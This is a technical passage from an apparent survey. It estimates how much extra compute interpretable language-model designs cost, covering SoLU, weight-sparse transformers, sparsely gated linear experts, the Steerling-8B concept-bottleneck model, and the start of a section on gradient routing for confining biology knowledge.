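With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, which puts k between 1.4 and 4, depending on how much text the larger model trains on. An extra normalisation step called LayerNorm removed this performance loss. It shifts and rescales a layer's outputs so that their average and spread are always the same. Elhage and colleagues trained normalised SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion weights, and each performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.

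| Design | Size of equivalent baseline | k with the same text | k if text grows with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | 0.5 to 0.7 times | 1.4 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| SoLU with normalisation | 0.95 to 1.05 times | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The differences in the second row are small enough to be noise. The new function slowed training by less than 1%. Elhage and colleagues used the baseline's settings for both designs and did not tune SoLU, so any bias in the comparison is probably against SoLU.

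#### How many neurons people could interpret

To test readability, the Anthropic team drew 60 random neurons from each of five SoLU models and their five baselines. Some of the paper's authors rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages on which it was strongly active. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

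In models of up to 40 layers, the raters found an interpretation for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of baseline neurons. Some neurons were quite specific, including three that responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. Before SoLU, the team had made almost no progress on the neurons in the earliest layers.

The gain was much smaller in the largest model, which had 64 layers. The raters could interpret 42% of its SoLU neurons and 33% of the baseline neurons. They judged 60 neurons from each model, so the difference is about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in large models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, but they did not test this.

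#### Whether superposition came back

Normalisation may let superposition return because it can amplify small outputs. When SoLU suppresses a feature spread over many neurons, it leaves a pattern of small outputs. If no neuron is strongly active, normalisation scales this pattern back up, and later layers can use it. The feature still influences the model, but someone who looks only at strong activations will miss it.

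One author checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Among passages that activated the neuron weakly, unrelated ones were much more common after normalisation than before it. He was not blinded, so the check is weaker evidence than the blinded ratings. Still, performance fell when SoLU made superposition harder and recovered when normalisation made it possible again, as expected if superposition is useful to the model.

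"Softmax Linear Units" was later updated with a warning about its rating method. The method examines only the strongest activations, so it is a poor guide to designs that aim to clean up those activations. So although SoLU with normalisation has a k of about 1, some of its features may be harder to find than in an ordinary model. The blinded ratings did not include SoLU without normalisation, so they do not measure how much readability it gains at a k of 1.4 to 4.

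### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed most of the connections between neurons, all of which SoLU leaves in place. (The survey of interpretable designs is by a different team, whose first author is also called Gao.) In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each.

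The models resemble GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The OpenAI team trained them on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by its larger models. At each training step, the AdamW optimizer adjusts every weight, including those at zero. The procedure then keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough to keep.

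Training starts with all the weights in use, and the fraction kept falls steadily until it reaches its target halfway through the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team also set three quarters of the outputs to zero at many points in each layer. It left one part dense, a table that predicts the next token from the current token alone. People can read such a table easily, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode common pairs of tokens.

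#### Circuit size as a measure of readability

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the right type of quotation mark. In another, it has to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it.

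The search gives every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the running list. A node that is switched off always outputs its average value over the training text. An optimizer adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The final circuit must reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The interpretability score is the number of edges in the circuit (nonzero weights that connect its nodes), averaged over the 20 tasks, and a lower score is better.

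Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary Python code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given level of task performance. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, the model did badly on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The comparison holds capability fixed but not compute. The paper does not report how much more compute the sparse model took, so the exact amount needed for the 16-fold reduction is unknown.

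#### A circuit that closes strings

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the team worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest closes Python strings, which must end with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened them.

When the model reads the opening mark, two neurons in the first feedforward layer set the values of two channels. One channel, the quote detector, is positive for either type of mark, and the other, the quote type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the model has to close the string, an attention head in a later layer gives most weight to earlier tokens whose "key" matches its current "query", and copies a "value" from them. The key comes from the quote detector and the value from the quote type classifier, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current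 position. A positive number there favours a double mark and a negative number a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have 41 edges in total, 32 of which this task does not use. Because the components have so few edges, Gao and colleagues think a researcher could have found the circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, because its six main channels have 283 edges.

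The nested-list circuit did allow the researchers to predict mistakes. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model indeed failed to close long nested lists correctly, as did dense models of similar capability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the full model to make errors, as the circuit implied it would. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because they concern inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

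#### What other researchers found in sparse models

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* is a replication that used models trained on simple English stories. It found smaller circuits on two tasks and a weaker effect on a third. It also found that the search for circuits can return ones that misrepresent what the model computes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They set one feedforward weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

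Short rules reliably explained 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. These two models differ in many ways, including their training text, so a second pair gives a fairer comparison. That pair shared an architecture and learned from the same simple stories, and the rates were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Weight sparsity therefore makes models more readable by this measure too. But no short rule reliably explained the other 85% of the weights sampled from OpenAI's model, even though they remained after a procedure that removes nearly all weights.

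#### The trade-off between capability and readability

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also varied the size and sparsity of their models. The models they plot have 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights and roughly 10 million to 1 billion weights in total. Their losses range from about 0.9 to 1.3, and their average circuit sizes from about 500 to 4,000 edges. The string-closing circuit, with nine edges, is therefore much smaller than a typical circuit.

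Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed total size makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed also makes circuits smaller, but lowers the loss. For example, one million nonzero weights are 10% of the weights in a 10-million-weight model and 0.1% of those in a billion-weight model. The larger model has fewer connections per neuron, but many more possible positions for them.

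This improvement takes compute. On a chip that doesn't skip zero weights, a model with 100 times as many weights needs about 100 times as many operations per token. Gao and colleagues found that spending compute on more training text lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

The compute penalty for this design therefore depends on how readable the model has to be. A developer who accepts average circuits of 4,000 edges can use a smaller or less sparse model, with a lower k, than one who needs 500. There may also be a limit on size, since the team found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an open problem.

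#### Where the 100–1,000 times figure comes from

In their discussion of limitations, Gao and colleagues state that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. They do not derive this figure from loss curves or equal-compute sweeps, identify the models they compared, or specify whether it refers to arithmetic operations or hardware time. It is their order-of-magnitude estimate, and is much less precise than the values of k that the methods in the previous section can produce.

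The degree of sparsity alone could explain a penalty of this size. Suppose a sparse model is exactly as capable as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a chip that also multiplies by the zeros performs 1,000 times as many operations for the sparse model as for the dense one. If 1 in 100 is nonzero, it performs 100 times as many. Nearly the whole penalty would then come from multiplying by zeros, and k would be close to 1 if one counted only operations on nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues do not separate this effect from differences in how efficiently the models learn. They do report that training leaves many neurons permanently inactive, which suggests that the sparse models also learn less efficiently.

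Skipping the zeros is difficult, according to the paper's appendix, because AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply large blocks of adjacent numbers. The nonzero weights are scattered, so almost every block contains mostly zeros, but the chip still has to multiply it. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its block-multiplying units and about 60 trillion elsewhere. The slower units can skip zeros, but the team found them worth using only when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. Some chips can also skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

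Another problem is that sparse weights can speed up only part of each training step. A step involves three matrix multiplications of about the same size for every weight matrix. One computes the layer's output, one passes the error back to the previous layer, and one calculates how each weight should change. Sparse weights can reduce the computation in the first two, but the third remains dense because the procedure needs a value for every weight to decide which ones to keep. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only about three times as fast.

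Moving gradually from dense to sparse weights also limits the savings. If the fraction of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, it averages about a quarter over the whole run, so skipping every zero would reduce the number of operations at most fourfold.

Some of this extra compute looks avoidable. Gao and colleagues tried making models sparse within the first few training steps and reached a similar final loss. They also suggest approximating the choice of which weights to keep, or making it less often. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes new training code that ran about three times as fast. But a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to bring each one to the right place, leaving less room for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense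 ones.

GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so a k of 100 to 1,000 would raise that to between $5 billion and $50 billion if the penalty stayed the same at that scale. The team does not expect to train frontier models this way, but hopes to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look in them for mechanisms that larger models might share. OpenAI also mentions more efficient training methods and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

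### Sparsely gated linear neurons

A mixture of experts avoids many of these hardware problems because each expert is a dense block of weights that the chip can use or skip as a whole. Neurons in such models may also be easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that these neurons carry fewer unrelated meanings than neurons in dense models. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that neurons are more likely to have a single meaning when a smaller share of experts is active. It suggests that this kind of sparsity might improve interpretability without reducing performance.

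Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its activation function. The resulting layer replaces the feedforward step and computes

output = Σ gᵢ · (aᵢ · z) · bᵢ

Here z is the input, and aᵢ and bᵢ are neuron i's lists of weights. The neuron multiplies z by aᵢ to get a single number, scales that number by the gate gᵢ, and adds the result times bᵢ to the output. The sum covers only the few neurons that a gating network selects for the current token.

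The neurons are divided into 16 groups, and the gating network picks eight from each, or 128 in total. In a model with about 4 billion weights, Schug's scaling rule gives each layer 160,000 neurons, so fewer than 0.1% are active for any token. Scoring every neuron individually would take a lot of compute, so the gating network treats each group of 10,000 as a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. It computes 200 scores, one for each row and column, and uses them to find the best eight combinations of row and column.

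Once the gating network has chosen the neurons and their gate values for a token, the rest of the layer is linear. A researcher can write the layer's effect on that token as a single matrix and analyse it with standard linear algebra. The gate values determine this matrix, so the layer processes tokens with similar gate values in similar ways.

#### The comparison at equal compute

Schug ran equal-compute sweeps at four budgets between 10^17 and 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, using a large collection of general text. He compared the new layer with a standard mixture of experts with 16 large experts, with PEER (an earlier design with single-neuron experts), and with two types of dense feedforward layer. He reports results as perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), so lower is better. The new layer beat the dense layers at every budget and was competitive with the other sparse designs.

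Removing the activation function makes the layer easier to analyse, and a further test isolates how this affects performance. At the largest budget, a model with 1.2 billion weights and no activation function reached a perplexity of 18.2. Adding one of three common activation functions worsened this to between 20.6 and 21.1. The selection of neurons already makes the layer respond differently to different inputs, and Schug concludes that this is enough without an activation function.

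The tuning could have biased the comparison in either direction. Schug tuned the training settings on a dense model and used them for every design, which should favour the dense layers. However, the learning rate he chose was the highest of the three he tried, so a higher one might have improved the dense models.

The comparison also counts only FLOPs. Schug notes that current chips are built for dense calculations, so equal FLOPs do not mean equal training time. The model also has to store billions of weights, although it uses few of them at a time.

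#### What a penalty below 1 shows

Schug does not convert the difference in loss into a compute penalty, but his results imply that k is below 1 at all four budgets when the baseline is dense. Much of this advantage probably comes from sparsity in general, since the ordinary mixture of experts also outperformed the dense layers. For the many developers who already use mixtures of experts for large models, the relevant baseline is the best one they could train, and k is probably closer to 1.

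The evidence on readability comes from a different and much smaller model, with four layers, trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple language. Schug recorded which neurons the gating network selected for each word and found that it often selected similar sets for related words. Characters' names formed one cluster, with pronouns nearby. The closest matches for "dog" in "big dog named Max" included other animals, such as "bunny" and "kitten". Even the closest matches for "wore" were distant and had no obvious connection with it.

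Schug also tested whether the selected neurons affect what the model recalls. The stories often pair a noun with an adjective, as in "The turtle was slow". He ran the model on one noun while forcing it to use the gates from another, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and it was stronger when he changed the gates at the noun than at the last word before the adjective. This suggests that the model retrieves the association as soon as it processes the noun.

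These results show that the selection of neurons is meaningful, but not that the model is easier to interpret than a dense one. Schug did not run the same tests on a dense model, and dense networks can also process related words in similar ways. He also did not measure interpretability with a score such as the share of interpretable neurons or the size of circuits. His analysis covers only the feedforward layers because he left attention unchanged.

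A k below 1 therefore shows that models can have this structure without losing capability at these budgets. It measures the capability cost of interpretability only if the structure also makes the larger models easier to understand, which nobody has tested. It may not, because the gain in readability from SoLU nearly disappeared in the largest model. Applying the circuit search or the single-weight test to Schug's billion-weight models and their dense baselines would give both a capability cost and a readability score for the same networks.

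## Training experiments with a built-in layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer that describes a network's internal state in terms of concepts that people have named. Its designers choose these concepts in advance and train the network to use them, whereas researchers studying a sparse model have to work out after training what each neuron means.

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept layer in 2020 for classifiers. To identify a bird, for example, such a network might first estimate whether the bird has a curved bill or a striped wing, then choose the species from a weighted sum of those estimates. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species. No fixed list of concepts covers everything in ordinary text, so later versions for generative models added a second set of concepts that the network learns without labels.

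Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied this design to language models and trained Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Guide Labs made the measurements in this section itself. It has a commercial interest in a low compute penalty because in June 2026 it introduced Clarity, a product that gives users access to the model.

### How the layer splits the model's state

The layer sits just before the output head, the last set of weights, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The state h is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Steerling-8B. The layer writes it as a sum of three lists:

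h = u + v + r

Here, u comes from the named concepts, v comes from the discovered ones, and r is the remainder. For each named concept i, a small network estimates the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. Each concept also has an embedding Kᵢ, which is a learned list of numbers. The layer computes u by summing pᵢKᵢ over all named concepts, and it computes v the same way from the discovered concepts. Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 discovered ones.

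The output head multiplies h by a list of weights w for each token y, so the token's score splits in the same way:

score(y) = u · w + v · w + r · w

The score for "goal", for instance, might be 3.5, with 2.0 from named concepts, 1.1 from discovered concepts and 0.4 from the remainder. The 2.0 from named concepts splits into one contribution per concept, such as 1.6 from football.

The split is exact because the layer defines r as whatever u and v leave out. As Madsen and colleagues note, adding r always restores h. The finished model therefore makes the same predictions with or without the layer, however good or bad the concepts are. An exact split is no evidence that the concepts matter, which depends largely on whether training keeps r small.

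The company first described the layer without a remainder. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) passed only u + v to the output head and reported that benchmark curves with and without the layer almost overlapped. Madsen and colleagues later tested the layer with and without the remainder on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Without the remainder, the loss was higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. These results are hard to reconcile with the almost overlapping curves, unless the earlier models differed in some other way. They also suggest that the final design loses little performance partly because some information can bypass the concepts.

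### What the model learns to minimise

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

L = L(text) + λ₁L(concept) + λ₂L(reconstruction) + λ₃L(independence)

The weights λ are all 1 in the scaling study. The first term is the usual loss on the text.

The concept loss compares the estimates pᵢ with labels on the training text. Each label covers a chunk of roughly 150 to 250 tokens and does not specify which token expresses the concept. The model therefore calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

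P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the estimates for that concept at successive tokens. Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give a P of 0.64. The loss is −log P if the chunk has the label and −log(1 − P) if it does not.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to capture what the named concepts would leave unexplained if they were correctly labelled, which pushes r towards zero. The independence loss penalises correlation between u and v to keep discovered concepts from duplicating named ones. Both losses adjust only the part of the network that computes v. Of the three added losses, only the concept loss competes with ordinary language learning for the transformer's weights, which is one reason to expect a modest reduction in capability.

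Training also drops parts of r at random, so the model can't rely on it completely. Another problem is leakage, in which a concept's estimate carries information its name does not suggest, as when a "sports" concept also encodes gender. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the model's estimates with the correct labels. When Madsen and colleagues tested phasing this replacement out completely, capability did not change, but the match between concepts and their names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if the concepts in one are much less meaningful.

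### Building the library of concepts

To derive the concepts, a language model with 24 billion weights tagged 44 million chunks of the training text, producing 14 million distinct tags. An algorithm grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The language model then named the remaining clusters, and further steps merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. A smaller model with 0.6 billion weights learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens.

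People generally found the names reasonable. Madsen and colleagues showed nine annotators lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names. In 55% of responses, the annotators recognised a concept in the list, and in 17% they called the list incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, human-written names 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

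The labels on the text are noisier. On text the labelling model had not seen, an automated judge scored its labels 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

### The scaling study

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models to measure the cost. Two were autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, as most language models do. The other two were diffusion models, which learn to fill in tokens hidden at random and can generate several tokens of a passage in any order. Only one family of each type had the concept layer.

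The experiments used equal-compute sweeps at four budgets per family, with four to six model sizes at each budget. The budgets ran from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs for the ordinary models and from 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 for the concept models. The concept models started higher because the concept layer is larger than the rest of the model at the smallest sizes. The budgets span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models, 31 for the concept models and about 50 overall, although the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude.

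The researchers fitted a power law with no floor to the total loss, and a Chinchilla-form law to estimate the floor. Ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

| Family | Exponent of total loss | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

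Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes "a small per-backbone offset on compute-optimal scaling, not a scaling tax". The backbone is the model without its concept layer.

### Why a fixed offset in the exponent is not a fixed penalty

In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues reported that the loss curves with and without the layer were essentially parallel on logarithmic axes. This would make the compute penalty k roughly constant, which is what the claim of a fixed cost originally meant. In the 2026 sweeps, however, the exponents with and without the layer differ by 0.010 for autoregressive models and 0.019 for diffusion models, and their confidence intervals do not overlap.

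The offset between the exponents is "fixed" only because each fitted power law has a single exponent. A constant k requires that offset to be zero. With exponents of −0.060 and −0.070, k changes as C^(0.060/0.070 − 1), or about C^(−0.14), so it falls by 28% with every tenfold increase in compute. For diffusion models, it falls by about 45%. An autoregressive concept model with a k of 2 at 10^20 FLOPs would break even at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, and beyond that it would need less compute than its baseline.

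The fits are poor evidence that concept models eventually outperform ordinary ones. The diffusion fit predicts that a concept model trained with Steerling-8B's compute will reach a loss of 2.61, which is below the estimated floor of 2.658 for ordinary diffusion models. If both fits were right, no ordinary diffusion model of any size could match that concept model. But an ordinary model with the right weights could always do as well, because a concept model makes the same predictions with its layer removed. The labels might help a model learn, since they carry information from other models, but they cannot make the text itself more predictable. The confidence intervals for the floors also overlap.

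#### The bias in the smallest models

Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the fixed size of the concept library and do not claim them as an advantage for concept models. A model with 10 million weights has to handle as many concepts as one with 8 billion, which raises the loss of the smallest concept models and makes improvement with scale look faster than it is.

Their formula for operations per token gives the size of one part of this effect. The table shows what k would be if the layer added operations but did not affect learning.

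| Weights in the model without the layer | k from extra operations alone |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.9 |
| 200 million | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.1 |
| 8 billion | 1.03 |

This part of the penalty shrinks with scale, but only by a factor of 1.2 if the best models grow from about 200 million to 1.5 billion weights across the concept sweeps, as the fitted growth rate roughly suggests. The autoregressive exponents imply that k falls by a factor of 1.6 over the same range. The rest of that fall could come from the difficulty of teaching a small model 33,732 concepts, or from the choice of settings. All the runs used the same learning rate, whatever their size or design, which the optimizer studies showed can create or hide a trend.

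A bias that makes the slope too steep could also hide a penalty that grows with scale. Even if the concept layer slightly slowed learning in large models, the handicap in the smallest models could make k appear to fall. Refitting without the smallest models, or increasing the number of concepts with model size, would help separate the two effects.

Madsen and colleagues plot the lowest loss at each budget but tabulate only exponents and floors, which show how k changes but not how large it is. The operation counts suggest that k is about 1.1 to 1.3 in the sweeps, before accounting for any effect on learning. The study is good evidence that the penalty does not grow steeply over the budgets tested, but it does not establish that the penalty is constant.

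The low figure at 8 billion weights also depends on keeping the library small. The company says it aims to reach millions of concepts. By the same formula, a million named concepts would add about 90% to Steerling-8B's operations per token, unless a new design reduced the computation they need.

### Predicting the loss of Steerling-8B

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens with 7.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweeps. Its actual loss was 2.72. The fit with a floor predicted 2.61, much closer than the power law without a floor, which predicted about 2.25.

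The gap of 0.11 between the actual loss (2.72) and the predicted loss (2.61) corresponds to a large difference in compute. At the fitted slope of −0.072, closing it would take (2.72/2.61)^(1/0.072), or about 1.8, times as much compute. The curve used for the prediction is flatter at this scale because it is approaching its floor. Closing the gap on that curve would take roughly three times as much compute, an estimate worked back from the published figures.

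Some of the miss may be due to differences in training text and schedule between Steerling-8B and the sweeps, rather than to the concept layer. The test compares a concept model with a forecast for concept models, so it shows that developers can predict the loss of a large concept model fairly well. It doesn't show how large the penalty is, because the forecast could be accurate whatever the penalty's size. To measure k at this scale, the company would need an ordinary diffusion model trained on the same text. That would take a lot of compute, since the main training run of Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours.

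### Costs outside the compute count

Madsen and colleagues include the concept layer's operations in training compute but not the labelling of the text. At about 1.2 billion operations per token, labelling 1.5 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, or about 2% of Steerling-8B's training compute. For a concept model built on 200 million weights, labelling each token takes about half as much compute as training on it. Developers can reuse the labels across runs, so each model's share of the labelling compute depends on how many models they train. These figures exclude tagging by the larger model and the human checks.

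The choice of diffusion may be a larger omission, since Guide Labs chose it partly for interpretability. To measure how much a word in the prompt matters, a researcher compares the model's output with and without that word. A diffusion model is trained on text with hidden tokens, so hiding the word still gives it the kind of input it was trained on, whereas an ordinary autoregressive model has no such stand-in for a missing word. Diffusion also makes it easier to control a whole phrase at once.

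A developer who would otherwise train an autoregressive model should count any compute lost by switching to a diffusion model as part of k. That amount can't be calculated from the study because it compares each concept family only with its own backbone. Madsen and colleagues state that they aimed to measure the layer's effect on a fixed backbone. The losses of the two model types also aren't directly comparable, because a diffusion model's loss is an estimated upper bound. The floor for the same diffusion models ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 depending on the estimation method. A developer could instead put the concept layer on an autoregressive model, but would lose the trained stand-in for missing words.

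### Comparisons with other companies' models

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reported that the model performed within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Madsen and colleagues later compared it with other models by compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% below the average of six open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

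This comparison does not measure k, because the models differ in their training text, methods and age as well as in their concept layers. Steerling-8B beat Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, which scored 48.2%. Taken literally, that result would put k below 0.5 if LLaMA 2 had twice the compute. Steerling-8B scored far below OLMo 2 7B, which reached 67.3%, but it also used less compute, so that result sets no upper or lower limit on k.

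The scores also reflect problems that had little to do with concepts. During pretraining, the main phase of training, the schedule eventually hid so much of the text that accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell by about a quarter from its peak. The text also contained too little mathematics and code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with a corrected schedule and a better mix of text, raised the average score by 10 percentage points. The gap widened again after the company trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions. It averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five other instruction-following models averaged 45.4%.

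### Whether larger concept models are easier to read

Unlike most studies of the cost, this one also tracks readability as models grow. Madsen and colleagues use four measures:

- The concept loss shows how well the model detects labelled concepts in new text.
- The independence loss shows how much the named and discovered parts overlap.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts instead of the remainder. It adds up the sizes of the three parts, ignoring their signs.
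- Concept alignment is an automated judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name.

All four measures improved with compute in both families of concept models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and data. Larger models did better on the concept and independence losses, perhaps because a longer list of numbers leaves more room to keep concepts apart. More training text mainly improved alignment, while contribution depended on both size and text. The best way to split a compute budget between the two therefore depends on which measure matters most.

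Compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models, and size and data together explained 62% to 94%. The company used both kinds of fit to predict Steerling-8B's scores.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
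| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs describes the independence loss as better than predicted. This is true of the compute-only fit, but the loss was about two and a half times as high as predicted by the more detailed fit, which explains more of the variation.

Steerling-8B's pretraining is a further reason for caution. The model's concept loss fell and then rose slowly, its independence loss jumped in the last third, and its alignment peaked near 4 in the first third before slipping to 3.73. Only contribution ended clearly higher, rising from 0.62 to 0.85. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise in independence loss to the schedules, and the loss fell after they changed the recipe. But training the model to follow instructions raised it to 2.86, the highest value reported at the end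 of any stage.

#### What the four measures can miss

The concept loss is low mainly because nearly every concept is absent from nearly every chunk. In the test of the labelling model, chunks had about eight predicted labels each. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same small probability would score about 0.0023, hardly worse than Steerling-8B's 0.002. Ismail and colleagues had earlier used a measure of detection on which a model can't score well just by predicting that most concepts are absent, and found that scores stayed flat as models grew.

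Concept contribution can be high even when the remainder decides the outcome. If named concepts add 5 to a score, discovered concepts subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the contribution is 10/11, or 91%, although the final score equals the remainder. The measure also counts discovered concepts, which have no names in advance, so a contribution of 0.876 doesn't mean named concepts account for 87.6% of a prediction.

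A language model scores alignment, so the measure has the usual weaknesses of an automated judge. The same model also tagged the text and named the concepts. All four measures require a concept layer, which an ordinary model lacks, so they cannot show how much readability the extra compute adds.

#### Whether the concepts cause the predictions

A forum discussion of the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs answers that the concepts lie on the path to the output and that anyone can inspect the remainder.

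Deleting a concept from the sum cannot answer the question. If r stays fixed, the score by definition changes by exactly that concept's contribution, and if the layer recalculates r, the score does not change.

Steering is a better test because it can fail. The researchers add a concept's embedding to the transformer's state in several layers and check whether the generated text turns to that concept. When Madsen and colleagues tried this on 72 concepts after pretraining, the text scored 1.07 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 for expressing it and 1.59 for quality. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength the researchers tried.

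The team concluded that the model had never learned to respond to such changes, so they added four short training phases to teach it this. In a matched test, these phases left benchmark scores almost unchanged. The final scores before instruction training were 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Steering can therefore influence what the model writes, but the text was still less fluent than what the earlier version wrote when prompted.

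## Training experiments with modular models

Sparse models and concept layers are meant to make a model's parts readable. Modular training can have the simpler goal of confining a kind of knowledge to weights the developer chose in advance. The most detailed measurements of how much capability is lost this way come from safety research. A model that can help develop a vaccine may also help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer may want to remove that knowledge from some copies of a model without damaging the model's other abilities.

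### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Each batch of training text produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. Training normally changes every weight. In gradient routing, a technique from 2024, a label on the text determines which weights may change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version called selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to separate.

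In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward neurons for biology. Wikipedia's classifier assigned a topic to every article, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They labelled a random tenth of the remaining text as non-biology and left the rest unlabelled.

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
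| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
| Treated as free of biology | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

On biology text, the procedure uses the whole model to make the prediction but sets the gradient of the general weights to zero. On text treated as free of biology, it switches off the biology weights, so the general weights learn to work without them. After training, the researchers permanently set the biology weights to zero.

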